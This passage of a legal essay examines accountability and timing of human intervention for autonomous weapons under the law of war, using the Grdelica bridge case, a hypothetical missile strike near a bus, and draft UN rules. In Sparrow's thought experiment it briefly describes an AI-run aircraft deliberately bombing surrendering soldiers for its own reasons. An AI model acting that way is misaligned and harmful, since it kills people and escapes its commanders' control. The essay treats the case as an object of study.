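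Many states call a precaution "feasible" if it is "practicable or practically possible" in the situation the attacker faces, judged on both humanitarian and military grounds. *Active and Passive Precautions in Air and Missile Warfare* (Sassòli and Quintin, 2014) explains that the United States, which has not joined the Protocol, prefers the word "practicable" and judges commanders by whether they acted reasonably. Sassòli and Quintin think "feasible" demands more than that, though never anything unreasonable. The British military manual tells commanders to consider the importance and urgency of the target, the available weapons, the weather, any civilians nearby and the risk to their own troops.

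### Two readings of the duty to cancel

Article 57 uses the word "feasible" in the duties to verify targets and choose weapons, but not in the duty to cancel attacks, which provides that "an attack shall be cancelled or suspended" if the problem becomes apparent. Read strictly, this could mean that somebody must be able to stop every attack until impact, because nobody can obey an unqualified duty to cancel without the means to do so. On a narrower reading, the duty binds only people who can stop the attack, so a gunner does not break it by failing to stop a shell in flight.

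The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) comes close to the strict reading for autonomous weapons. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that instructions issued before an attack are not enough precaution on their own, because the duty to cancel continues. Attackers must keep updating their information until launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack. Designers must therefore let the user monitor the circumstances, intervene and deactivate the weapon in time.

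However, the ICRC does not require this of every weapon. It describes the duty as doing everything "feasible" to cancel an attack, and it would accept an autonomous weapon that nobody can stop if the weapon can destroy or neutralise itself and has a backup that deactivates it once it no longer serves its purpose. Such a mechanism would limit a search that went on too long, but would not save a bus that stopped beside the launcher during the planned flight. The ICRC also excludes missiles that only lock on to a target somebody has already chosen, so its position does not make ordinary fire-and-forget missiles unlawful.

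Jensen takes the narrower view of ordinary weapons. He accepts that nobody can cancel some attacks once they have begun, such as firing a missile or a field gun, and says the attacker must keep applying the law until launch. But he says every autonomous weapon must be able to cancel or suspend an attack, using evidence it receives from outside or gathers itself. He does not think a person has to do the cancelling, so a missile that recognised buses and turned away could meet his requirement.

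A fire-and-forget missile that searched for launchers but could not recognise a bus would probably fail Jensen's requirement. If a person had picked the launcher and the missile only had to fly there, it would count as an ordinary weapon, although people on a bus would be in the same danger. The difference might be justified because the user of a weapon that finds its own targets can get more wrong at launch.

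For weapons in general, the narrower reading is more convincing, because the strict one would have outlawed most of the artillery that states owned when they negotiated the treaty. But the narrower reading, like the view that accountability belongs at the last chance to intervene, would give forces an incentive to use weapons that nobody can stop after launch. The duty to choose weapons carefully partly offsets this incentive, since it applies before launch, when the commander can still pick a different weapon or wait.

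### The Grdelica bridge

NATO's bombing of a railway bridge in Serbia on 12 April 1999 shows how these duties work in practice. A committee reviewed the bombing to help the prosecutor of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) decide whether to investigate NATO's air campaign. Its *Final Report to the Prosecutor* gives the following account.

At about 11.40 a.m., an aircraft many miles away launched a guided bomb at the bridge over the Grdelica gorge. NATO said the bridge was part of a supply route for Serb forces in Kosovo. While the bomb was in flight, a five-carriage passenger train came onto the bridge. The person controlling the bomb noticed movement at the last instant but could not divert the bomb, which cut one of the carriages in half. The crew saw that the bridge was still standing, circled back and aimed a second bomb at the other end. By then the train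 had slid forward, and smoke and cloud hid much of the bridge. The second bomb also hit the train. At least ten people died.

NATO's commander, General Wesley Clark, played the cockpit video the next day and said that the train had appeared on the crew's small screen with "less than a second to go". Ekkehard Wenz, a German who analysed the footage, argued that the crew had considerably more time. Amnesty International's *"Collateral Damage" or Unlawful Killings?* (2000) cites a German newspaper's report that NATO had shown the video at three times its real speed. A NATO spokesman told Amnesty that staff speeded up the tapes because analysts had so many to watch.

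The committee did not think the dispute affected the outcome. Even on Wenz's estimate, it wrote, the person controlling the bomb probably had "less than 7 or 8 seconds" to react while flying in a fast aircraft and probably doing several other things. It also doubted Wenz's claim that the crew had aimed at the train, because the cross hairs had stayed on the bridge.

The difference between one second and seven could matter for the first bomb. Hardly anyone could notice a train, recognise it and steer a bomb away in under a second. Seven seconds might have been enough if the crew were watching the approach to the bridge and could still steer the bomb near the end of its flight. The committee did not establish how late they could steer it. It called the bombs laser-guided, but Amnesty International quotes a press report that the weapon was an AGM-130, which the crew can guide by video as it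 nears the target. Schmitt and Thurnher list the AGM-130 as a "launch and leave" weapon, so even specialists' labels do not show whether a crew could have intervened.

The ICTY committee found no sufficient basis for investigating the first bomb. Its members disagreed about whether the crew had been reckless in releasing the second, but they all recommended against an investigation, and they saw no reason to investigate the crew's superiors either. The committee asked whether credible information tended to show that somebody had committed a crime within the tribunal's jurisdiction. A force can fail to take a feasible precaution without anyone committing a war crime, so the recommendation does not establish that NATO complied with Article 57. The committee also worked entirely from documents and did not visit Yugoslavia.

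Amnesty was much more critical. It argued that NATO should have checked for approaching trains before the first bomb, for example by flying an aircraft over the area, and could then have waited for the train to cross. It also said the second bomb appeared to violate the duty to cancel, because the crew knew the train was on the bridge. The only excuse would have been that destroying the bridge at that moment was important enough to justify the likely deaths, but NATO had not argued this.

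Amnesty's stronger criticism concerns the second bomb. Flying low over the bridge might have exposed an aircraft to enemy fire, and commanders may consider that risk when deciding what is feasible. After the first bomb, however, the crew could have avoided more deaths by keeping the second on the aircraft, which required neither quick reactions nor a steerable weapon. Whether the two bombs count as one attack or two makes little difference, since the crew should have either suspended the attack already under way or not launched a new one.

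The case gives some support to the view that accountability belongs at the decision to fire. The best chance to protect the passengers came before the release of each bomb, and the controller probably saw the train too late to divert the first one. But the crew then knew that there was a train on the bridge. If the attack had used a single missile, that knowledge would have been useful only to investigators, but with several weapons, it should have changed the crew's next decision.

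NATO did suspend an attack two days later, on vehicles near Djakovica in Kosovo. By the committee's timeline, someone questioned at about 12.40 whether the convoy was military, and an order to suspend the attack followed at around 1 p.m. Some 70 to 75 civilians died. Quéguiner thinks the planners were right to act on their doubts but may still be liable because those doubts should have arisen before the first strikes. The delay of about 20 minutes between the doubts and the order also shows that a headquarters can act much more slowly than a weapon.

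### McFarland's minimum level of intervention

In *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks*, the Australian legal scholar Tim McFarland asks what people need in order to do what the law already requires of them, rather than choosing a fixed moment until which somebody must be able to intervene. By "intervention" he means direct involvement in operating a weapon, such as assessing a target or aiming, and not the wider control that a state exercises through training, weapons reviews and rules of engagement. The law of war sets no specific minimum for direct intervention, but it places duties on people, so they must be able to intervene enough to meet whatever duties they normally bear.

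This requires them to have enough information about the attack, the weapon and its surroundings, and enough ability to change what the weapon does when circumstances change. A controller with live video but no working link, or a working link but no video, could not meet a duty to spare the bus.

McFarland's test alone cannot settle whether a weapon must have a link to an operator. If the duty to cancel lasts until impact, someone must be able to cancel the attack until then. If the duty binds only people who already have that power, the test adds no requirement for a missile that nobody can stop. McFarland acknowledges that some treaty provisions suggest a very high standard, while in practice states often tolerate missiles that nobody can guide in flight and mines that nobody watches.

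McFarland treats intervention as risk management. With a manually operated weapon, the responsible person's main task is to operate it lawfully. In an autonomous weapon, the control system does part of the operator's job, so the person must watch for and respond to developments that would unacceptably raise the risk of an unlawful result. McFarland particularly worries about complex software, automated systems that tend to fail in situations their designers did not plan for, and "runaway failure", in which a weapon keeps going wrong because nobody can stop it. He also recognises that autonomy may reduce the need for intervention without making an unlawful result more likely.

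To apply this approach to the missile strike, suppose that a bus stops beside the launcher once an hour, at no fixed time, and stays for two minutes. With a fire-and-forget missile, the chance that a bus is there at impact is 2 minutes in 60, or 1 in 30. With a re-programmable missile, a perfect controller could save every bus except one that arrived in the last 30 seconds before impact, which would reduce the risk to 1 in 120. If the controller succeeds in only 62 per cent of the cases where there is time, as in the invented example in the previous section, the risk is about 1 in 56, just over half the risk with the fire-and-forget missile.

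A commander can use calculations like this to compare a data link with other precautions. Attacking at night, when no buses run, might protect the passengers better than any controller could. In a similar example that Quéguiner gives from the Second World War, the Allies bombed factories in occupied territory while the workers were away. The calculations do not determine how much risk is acceptable, which depends on how many people the bus carries and how important the launcher is.

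### Must a force use the recallable missile?

Suppose the ship carries both kinds of missile. The closest existing debate is about whether forces that own precision-guided bombs must use them. One view is that the law lets the attacker choose the weapon, as long as the expected civilian harm is not excessive. Some lawyers add that a duty to use the most precise weapon would be unfair because it would hold rich states to a higher standard than poor ones.

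Quéguiner rejects both arguments. The treaty requires attackers to minimise civilian harm, not just to avoid excessive harm, and "feasible" already means that more capable forces may have to do more. He concludes that states have no duty to buy the most precise weapons, even if they can afford them, but must use those they own when practically possible. Sassòli and Quintin largely agree. They endorse the wording of an expert manual on air warfare, under which there is no general duty to use precision weapons, but an attacker may sometimes be unable to meet its other duties without them.

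The same reasoning applies to a recallable missile if recall would prevent civilian deaths, even if the missile is no more precise than a fire-and-forget one. The ICRC says explicitly that the duty to choose weapons carefully may sometimes require an attacker to use an autonomous weapon that allows rapid intervention rather than one that does not, or to use a weapon that is not autonomous at all.

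Schmitt and Thurnher, who oppose a ban on autonomous weapons, reach a similar result. They hold that an attacker may not use an autonomous weapon if a human-controlled one is available, would probably harm fewer civilians, and would not reduce the chance of success or put its operator at significant risk. Conversely, the attacker should prefer the autonomous weapon if it would cause less harm without a military disadvantage. On either account, a person's presence matters only because of the harm that recall would prevent.

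Several military considerations could still justify the fire-and-forget missile. The ICTY committee noted that a commander choosing between weapons may consider stocks, likely future needs, the timing of the attack and the risk to friendly forces. A commander with only two re-programmable missiles left could reasonably save them for targets in a city and use a fire-and-forget missile against a launcher in an empty desert. But if the target is beside a public road, the ship has plenty of both missiles and the link is likely to work, it is hard to see how choosing the fire-and-forget missile could be lawful.

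Critics of a duty to use precise weapons also warn that it would discourage states from developing them. Quéguiner answers that armies want precision mainly for military reasons, so they will buy such weapons anyway. This is a good answer for a link that lets a force redirect a missile to a more valuable target, but it is less convincing for one that can only abort an attack, because the force gets less for its cost. There is no general duty to buy recallable weapons, so a force that never acquires any avoids the duty to choose them, although it must still consider other precautions, including not attacking.

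### Does a data link create a duty to watch it?

Article 57's general duties probably require a force to monitor a weapon's data link when that is feasible and could protect civilians, although the article does not mention data links. The ICRC's demand for information during the attack gives this reading some support. Schmitt and Thurnher similarly think attackers must make full use of a weapon's own sensors, and must add outside sources if these would measurably improve identification of the target and are militarily feasible to use. They would not require a reconnaissance drone if the risk of losing it was too great for the expected benefit, or if it was needed more urgently elsewhere. A force could therefore sometimes justify leaving a missile unmonitored, but not if it had simply failed to assign someone to the task.

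The legal standard may rise as equipment improves. Fury is an uncrewed aircraft meant to fly ahead of piloted fighters, draw enemy fire and send back information. The Lieber Institute's *Clarity and Consequence* (2025) argues that if Fury gives pilots a clearer picture and more time, they will be legally expected to verify targets more carefully and call off more attacks when in doubt. Mistakes that were once excusable may then look like negligence. By the same reasoning, an officer with live video of the road has less excuse for failing to notice a bus than one with only a map.

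This could give forces a reason not to watch the screen, so that no bus could "become apparent". The duty of constant care is the best answer to that tactic. Quéguiner says a tank driver who sees civilians under a bridge cannot continue in "wilful blindness". It would be strange if a commander could avoid the same criticism by switching off the video before the civilians arrived.

The Lieber Institute argues that operators can meet the duty to cancel only if their override works reliably, including under electronic attack, and calls for guaranteed limits on how long an override takes. It also recommends that the system record warnings, the information shown to the operator and any attempt to intervene. For the missile strike, this record would show whether the bus had appeared on the controller's screen and whether an order to divert the missile had failed to get through.

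## Who can be held to account when the last decision came long before the strike

A court can punish someone for the bus passengers' deaths only if that person committed a crime. Serious crimes generally require a prohibited act and a guilty mind (*mens rea*) at the same time. If an officer launches a missile in good faith, then sees a bus on the screen an hour later and is pleased, the officer did not have a guilty mind at the time of the launch.

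A soldier who shoots somebody a few metres away knows when firing whom the bullet will hit, but with an autonomous weapon the act and that knowledge can be hours apart. *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike* (Gaeta, 2024) concludes that the weapon's own choice of target cannot be the criminal act. The relevant war crimes consist of directing or launching an attack, and the person who uses the weapon does that, even if the weapon then malfunctions. In the missile strike, the act therefore takes place at launch, and a court would ask what the commander and the launching officer knew then, almost two hours before impact.

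Under the Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court (ICC), directing an attack at civilians is a crime even if the attack misses. Additional Protocol I requires death or serious injury, so a prosecutor must also show that the launch caused that harm. This is harder after a long flight, because other causes can intervene. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, expects the test to be whether the developer or user could have foreseen the result. She found no prosecution for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon, so much of this law is untested.

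### What the officer knew at launch

Bo (2022), in *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describes a weapon that someone has programmed to attack a tank but that hits a bus full of civilians. Suppose that the missile makes a similar mistake and attacks the bus instead of the launcher. Whether the officer is guilty of attacking civilians depends on the officer's state of mind at launch:

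| State of mind | What the officer thought | Enough for the ICC? | Enough under Protocol I? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct intent | Wanted to hit a bus | Yes | Yes |
| Indirect intent | Was virtually certain that the missile would hit one | Yes | Yes |
| *Dolus eventualis* | Saw that it might, and accepted that | Disputed | Yes |
| Recklessness | Saw the risk, dismissed it and launched | No | Yes |
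| Negligence | Missed a risk that a careful officer would have seen | No | Probably not |

According to Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025), the ICC declined in the Katanga case to extend liability to people who merely foresee and accept a risk. Bo notes that lawyers still disagree about whether accepting a risk can ever satisfy the Rome Statute's requirement of intent and knowledge.

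In the original version of the strike, the missile hits the launcher and kills the passengers beside it. The possible crime is a disproportionate attack. Under both treaties, the attacker must know that the attack will cause excessive civilian deaths, and recklessness is not enough. The officer launched before any bus had arrived and so did not have that knowledge.

Knowing the bus timetable would not change this. In the earlier example of the hourly bus, a fire-and-forget missile has a 1 in 30 chance of killing the passengers. An officer who launches anyway may be reckless, but is far from certain that they will die. Over a hundred such strikes, the chance of killing at least one busload would be about 97 per cent, although no officer would have expected it from any one launch. A general who planned all hundred strikes would be almost certain of the result. It is unclear whether a court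 would treat that certainty about the campaign as knowledge about the one attack that killed the passengers.

Users can also learn from experience how a weapon behaves. Gaeta suggests that someone who uses an autonomous weapon that has already attacked unintended targets might be found to have intended the next such attack. The first officer to use the missile beside a road may therefore have a defence that is unavailable to later officers who know it has hit unintended targets.

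Bo sees a wider problem in how the treaties define crimes. The law of war prohibits attacks that are not directed at a specific military target, but neither treaty makes them a separate crime. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia and later the ICC prosecuted such attacks as attacks on civilians. This fits awkwardly because most people who attack indiscriminately are risking civilians' lives, not trying to kill them. Gaeta reports that Bo thinks the ICC must either read "intentionally" to include the most serious risk-taking or leave most indiscriminate attacks unpunished.

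Even the broader reading would not make everyone liable. The Asser Institute's *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute*, a summary of Bo's research, explains that working with a machine changes what people notice and understand, so they may not foresee the risk. For example, an officer whose screen shows a clear road has not accepted the risk of hitting a bus.

### Failing to stop the missile

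The controller who sees the early bus has the knowledge that the officer lacked, but has not launched anything. To convict the controller, a court would have to treat a failure to act as a way of committing the crime, which lawyers call "commission by omission". Bo identifies several conditions:

- The law must treat the omission as equivalent to an act. Most national criminal laws can do this, and Protocol I obliges states to punish grave breaches that result from a failure to act when there was a duty to do so. The Rome Statute has no such provision. Its drafters deleted one, and scholars disagree about what follows.
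- The crime must normally consist of causing a result. The crimes in Protocol I do, because they require death or injury, but the ICC's versions consist of directing or launching an attack.
- The person must have had a duty to act. Bo thinks the duty to suspend an unlawful attack can supply it, although a defence lawyer might argue that watching an attack is different from carrying it out.
- The person must have been able to act.

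The controller must also have a guilty mind, which is assessed during the usable window rather than at launch. Suppose the controller sees the early bus, knows the passengers will almost certainly die, has standing orders to divert the missile and decides to let it continue. If the deaths are clearly excessive, this is the strongest case for convicting anyone involved in the strike. It would probably have to go to a national court, because the ICC might decide the controller had not "launched" an attack.

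If the controller was looking at a phone, the case is much weaker, since inattention is usually negligence at most. Ordinary criminal law can be stricter. In 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot ran a red light near Los Angeles at high speed and killed two people in another car. According to Gaeta, the driver was found criminally responsible because the law still required them to stay alert. An equally inattentive controller could lose a military career without having committed a war crime.

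Neglecting precautions is not itself a crime under either treaty, so leaving the video unwatched would not make anyone at headquarters a war criminal.

If the controller needs permission and asks for it, the commander learns about the bus and may be criminally responsible for refusing. If the commander cannot be reached in time, the controller may lack the ability to act that the law requires. In the case of the late bus, nobody had that ability. Bo accepts that this requirement protects operators. The Asser Institute's *Meaningful human control over autonomous weapons and international criminal law* summarises her proposal for a treaty that would give individuals a legal duty to act and ensure that they can carry it out. She thinks it is fair to convict them for failing to stop an attack only if they have both the duty and the ability to fulfil it.

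### Can a missile be a subordinate?

Prosecutors can also use the doctrine of command responsibility to charge people who neither launched the missile nor watched it. A commander can be guilty of failing to prevent or punish a subordinate's crime if the commander had effective control over the subordinate and knew, or had reason to know, about the crime. For military commanders, the ICC's standard is that they "should have known", which is much easier to prove than intent.

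The doctrine of command responsibility is attractive for autonomous weapons because, if a missile counted as the commander's subordinate, a prosecutor would only have to show that the commander should have known it might hit a bus. Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias defend a version of this idea for autonomous cyber weapons. They argue that commanders can withdraw or replace a weapon and limit where and when it operates, which resembles their control over soldiers.

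Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, replies that commanders make such decisions about every weapon they own. Effective control is a relationship between people and includes the power to discipline subordinates. A commander who discovers a soldier's crime must punish the soldier or report the crime to someone who can, but a missile cannot be disciplined in either way. She also mentions a study in which staff at the Dutch Ministry of Defence attributed more agency to an autonomous weapon than to a drone with a human operator. That perception may explain why people are tempted to compare the weapon to a subordinate, but it does not give the weapon legal duties.

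The doctrine also requires an underlying crime. Buchan and Tsagourias think it is enough for the weapon to perform the outward act, such as attacking civilians. They compare the weapon to a soldier who is excused because of a mental disorder but whose act remains unlawful. Spadaro objects that such excuses are exceptional, whereas no existing weapon can form the intent that the crime requires. Her position is more convincing because, under Buchan and Tsagourias's view, a commander could be guilty of a war crime through carelessness about a machine, while the person who launched it would be guilty only if they acted with intent or knowledge.

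In the missile strike, the commander could still be responsible for the controller's crime. A commander could be guilty if they should have known that the controller meant to ignore civilians and did nothing, or if they learned about the crime the next day and did not report it. Command responsibility is therefore unusual because it covers conduct both before and after the strike. But if the controller only panicked or looked away, there is no underlying crime, so the lower standard of knowledge for commanders makes no difference.

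Military discipline can hold a commander to account without proof of a crime. In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler gives the example of an American captain who is asleep when her ship is involved in a negligent collision. The Navy relieves her of command because a captain answers for the ship even when absent from the bridge. A force could apply the same rule to a commander whose missile killed a busload of people.

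### The engineer's distance from the war

A war crime must have a connection to an armed conflict, but an engineer may write a missile's software years before the attack. Gaeta thinks the law of war crimes will usually not cover programmers, because they normally work in peacetime and not for a particular war. She reports that Bo disagrees, arguing that programmers continue to influence a weapon through its software after activation and could be responsible if they could foresee the crime.

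The objection about peacetime is weaker for software updated during a war. If the engineer had updated the missile for this front last week, knowing that it would now attack buses, the connection to the conflict would be clear. The engineer's state of mind would still matter, and an engineer who had warned users that the missile could not recognise civilians would have a good defence, whenever the work took place.

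Gaeta raises another possibility for lawyers to explore, though she does not present it as existing law. If courts held that the duty to review new weapons under Article 36 of Protocol I also binds individuals, people who approved a weapon after a seriously deficient review might be criminally responsible. The relevant decision would then be the approval, made long before any target existed.

### The state answers without a guilty individual

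State responsibility avoids most of these difficulties because it does not depend on anyone's guilt. Alternatives Humanitaires (2026) notes that a state is responsible for its internationally wrongful acts, including those involving artificial intelligence. Members of the armed forces act on the state's behalf, and Protocol I makes the state responsible for everything they do and may require it to pay compensation.

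Bérénice Boutin, another international lawyer, has questioned whether this works when nobody can intervene after activation, because the link between the human decision to use the weapon and the breach may then be too weak. She would instead treat the weapon as acting under the state's direction. Gaeta answers that a soldier's conduct counts as the state's because the soldier is performing a function of the state, whether or not that conduct caused the breach. Gaeta also points out that Boutin accepts the decision to deploy as a sufficient link when an operator has only a limited ability to abort. It is hard to see why removing that ability should make the state less responsible.

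In the case of the early bus, the state is responsible for the conduct of the controller and the commander and for any slow procedure, so a court would not need to decide which was most at fault. If headquarters knew about the bus in time to cancel the attack and should have done so, the state broke the law even if no individual had the state of mind needed for a crime.

However, somebody must still show that the state broke a rule. The proportionality rule concerns the civilian harm that people expected, so a well-planned strike on the launcher probably remains lawful if a late bus happens to stop beside it. If the missile misidentifies the bus as a launcher, the answer is less clear. *Introduction*, Gaeta and Bo's opening essay in a journal issue on these questions, describes Abhimanyu Jain's view that an honest and reasonable mistake does not breach the ban on attacking civilians. Gaeta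 and Bo disagree, because the ban makes no exception for mistakes. On their reading, the strike on the school in Minab would have been unlawful even if everyone involved had reasonably relied on the outdated map.

A finding against the state gives victims' families a better chance of compensation and an official admission. But it may leave the people who made the decisions without consequences, and outsiders often cannot prove a breach because the necessary information is secret.

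### Sparrow's responsibility gap

The legal problem is that a court may find nobody guilty. The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow raised a deeper moral worry in *Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007), which asks whether anybody would even deserve the blame. He imagines an aircraft run by artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. It has not malfunctioned. It has decided, for reasons of its own, that keeping them prisoner would cost too much. His argument runs as follows:

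1. It is wrong to fight with a weapon if, typically, nobody can justly be held responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers are not responsible if they disclosed the weapon's limits, or if it has learned to make choices that they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commander is not responsible if the weapon really chose its own target, because the commander's orders did not determine that choice.
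4. The weapon is not responsible, because nobody can punish something that cannot suffer.
5. Nobody else is a plausible candidate, so it is wrong to use such weapons.

Sparrow defends the opening premise by appealing to respect for the dead. He argues that killing people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them "like vermin", and that their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. He accepts that nobody is to blame for some accidents, but he objects to weapons that would make this normal.

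Sparrow compares such machines to child soldiers, who can make decisions but do not fully understand their moral significance. Their commander does not fully control them, and they cannot bear the blame. The comparison also suggests a reply to Sparrow. When a commander sends armed children into a village, we blame the commander for the killings as well as for recruiting children, and the lack of control over them is part of the accusation.

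Miller (2025) argues that politicians or commanders who deploy a weapon they know, or should know, is unpredictable are morally responsible for the unjust deaths that result. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share that responsibility. Michael Robillard goes further in the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *What the present debate about autonomous weapons is getting wrong* (2017), writing that there are "no killer robots, just us". He denies that the machine makes any decision of its own for which people could escape responsibility.

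Sparrow anticipated part of this reply. He agrees that a commander who fires long-range artillery accepts the risk that shells will land in the wrong place. He says the same approach might work for autonomous weapons if they were merely unpredictable. But he thinks it would be unfair to punish a commander for the choices of a machine that acts for its own reasons. The disagreement is therefore about what "autonomous" means. The missile in the hypothetical strike finds launchers and has no reasons of its own, so even Sparrow could treat it like artillery. His argument is stronger for weapons that learn and plan. A commander who used such a weapon knowing it might bomb surrendering soldiers would still have taken that risk, but Sparrow is right that taking the risk differs from ordering the massacre.

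Filler argues that the gap results from "deliberate or negligent institutional choice", not from any feature of the technology. Leaders can use a machine's recommendation as a "moral car wash", which lets them feel that they authorised a technical procedure instead of a killing. He would place more responsibility on the people who set a weapon's limits and authorise its use, and forbid weapons whose behaviour nobody can predict well enough. This closes the moral gap only if the institution investigates its leaders. The institution that left the responsibilities unclear would often be in charge of clarifying them.

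Heller replies that war already has such gaps. If a normally reliable cruise missile malfunctions and kills civilians, the soldier who fired it has committed no crime, so autonomous weapons are worse only if they make such cases more common. Bo accepts that the gap exists but does not accept that it is inevitable. She cites Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan's account of how everyone involved in an air strike can blame someone else. Calling the result a "mistake" can then hide a failure in how the force chooses targets. Software adds to the number of people involved, so a gap that was tolerable when rare could become routine.

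### Does a late chance to intervene close the gap?

A chance to stop an attack after launch can make someone accountable, if that person can really use it. In the example of the early bus, a controller who sees the passengers in time to stop the attack but chooses not to is responsible for their deaths in a way that nobody would have been without the link to the weapon. Gaeta and Bo argue that the ability to supervise and stop an attack would help courts convict people who fail to do so.

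But a late approval may only put somebody in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, where a person takes the blame for a system they had little control over. Bo discusses a report by +972 Magazine on Lavender, software that the Israeli army used to mark people in Gaza as targets. One source said that officers normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was male. Legally, such an officer may count as the person who launches the attack. But the officer knows little beyond what the software displays, and the people who decided that 20 seconds was enough are further from the crime. Bo fears that courts will put too much responsibility on operators like these.

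Sparrow requires that somebody can *justly* be held responsible. Adding a controller who has no time to act would not meet this condition, because blaming that person would be no more just than blaming the missile. Forces should therefore add a controller in order to save people, and blame the controller only when saving them was possible.

In the case of the late bus, a link and a controller make no difference, so accountability depends on whether it was reasonable to launch with a 30-second gap at the end of the flight. If it was not, the commander who accepted the gap deserves blame for the deaths. A court might still be unable to convict, but states could change that by making it a crime to launch an attack with reckless disregard for civilians. If the risk was reasonable, no guilty person has escaped punishment, but the passengers' families would still have a strong moral claim to an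 explanation and compensation from the state that fired the missile.

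## What rules on timing states have adopted or proposed

No treaty specifies how late a person must be able to stop an autonomous weapon. The rules that governments have adopted or discussed differ mainly in when they require a person to act. Some require only careful decisions before launch, while others also require that someone be able to intervene during the attack, or that someone approve the target shortly before the strike.

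### Judgement under the American directive

Under the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, designers must build autonomous weapons in a way that leaves "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force to the commander and the operator. The phrase dates from 2012 and does not specify when that judgment must occur. In *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, Jacqueline Viteznik, an analyst at Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that an operator could comply by approving a recommendation after barely scanning it. She thinks a force could even comply without any human approval.

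The Directive's one rule about time requires a weapon to complete its attacks within a period and an area that match what the commander and operator intended, or else to stop or seek further instructions. But the commander chooses the period, so a six-hour search complies if the commander intended six hours. In the missile strike, the missile arrives when expected, searches the small area it was given and finds a launcher. The rule would not require it to stop or contact anyone because of the bus.

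Under the Directive, investigators would look mainly at the people who approved the weapon and the commander who decided to use it. They could face discipline for ignoring the Directive, but breaking an internal policy is not in itself a crime. The Directive's wording may change in the revision due after the June 2026 memorandum.

### The Red Cross limits

In 2021 the ICRC recommended that states limit how long, over what area and on what scale an autonomous weapon may operate, and suggested using such weapons only where there are no civilians. A commander can set these limits before launch. The ICRC also called for effective human supervision that allows timely intervention and deactivation, which requires someone to be on duty after launch.

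The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) argues for two further rules about targets. One would ban autonomous weapons that target people. The other would limit the weapons' targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships.

Both would reduce how much can change between activation and impact. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use before the strike. The bus was a lawful target only because of how the enemy was using it, whereas a tank remains a military object whatever its crew is doing. People's status can change even faster, since a soldier may surrender or be wounded after activation. However, restricting the targets would not help the passengers in the missile strike, because the missile is aimed at the launcher, which is military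 by nature, and not at their bus.

ICRC legal adviser Georgia Hinds told NPR in November 2026 that "the commander remains accountable" for the lawful use of force. Adding a supervisor would not change that, but a second person would have to explain why the attack continued.

### What the UN text requires after activation

From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts, open to all parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, drafted "elements" for a possible agreement. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft of 18 December 2025, lists measures that states should take to ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control". (LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapon systems.) Several of them concern timing:

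- Before activation, limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks that the weapon can carry out by itself.
- During the operation, prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention.
- Ensure that weapons "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or incorporate" a mechanism that destroys, deactivates or neutralises them.

The words "and/or" greatly weaken the last measure. A fire-and-forget missile with no data link would comply if it destroyed itself after searching for ten minutes without finding a target, even though nobody could stop it from hitting the launcher while a bus was there. The draft also doesn't define "timely".

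The convention already contains precise time limits of this kind. Under its 1996 protocol on mines, at least 90 per cent of anti-personnel mines scattered from a distance, for example by artillery, must destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand may still work after 120 days. So states can agree on numbers for when a device must switch itself off, but they have not yet agreed on any number for how long a person must be able to intervene.

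The experts' draft changed several times in its last week. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) reports that on 1 September 2026 the paragraph on control still included the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon. The group adopted its final report by consensus three days later. The following week, at the preparatory meeting covered in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told the same meeting that the report specifies how people exercise control, but he did not mention deactivation. The December wording is therefore a guide to what states were discussing, but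 not to what they finally accepted.

In one change, "human judgement and control" became "control and human judgment", which could suggest that only the judgement has to be human. Human Rights Watch wanted "human" attached to both words. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece also preferred the old order but accepted the new one because it thought the text made clear that people exercise the control. Under the new wording, if a missile recognised buses and turned away by itself, a state could call that control even if nobody was watching.

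Two delegations' comments show how early the required judgement could come. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Pakistan explained that, under the control paragraph, people are expected to determine from a weapon's anticipated effects that using it will be lawful. Because this is a forecast, people can make it before launch, but Pakistan argued that they can do so only if the weapon is predictable and reliable. Just before the report's adoption, Turkey said for the record, according to a United Nations transcript, that the text does not require "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. This was Turkey's own interpretation, but a state that shared it could comply with the text without a controller.

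At the same session, the chair explained that people have chosen a "specific group of targets" only if they have picked the group themselves, such as a particular enemy formation. Under the definition, a weapon that can select its own targets from a class of objects counts as autonomous, whatever its designers intended, so the missile in the hypothetical strike counts. A missile that could attack only one launcher chosen by a person would apparently not count, however long before impact the person chose it.

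The December draft holds states and individuals responsible for their decisions across a weapon's "entire life cycle" and requires them to work within a responsible chain of command. It does not divide the blame among the engineer, the commander, the officer and the controller. It also required states to have effective ways of investigating incidents. Without a serious investigation, nobody outside the force would learn what the controller had seen. Russia wanted to delete the investigation paragraph as interference in domestic affairs. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair then reduced it to its essentials so that it would not dictate internal matters.

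### Different levels of control for different weapons

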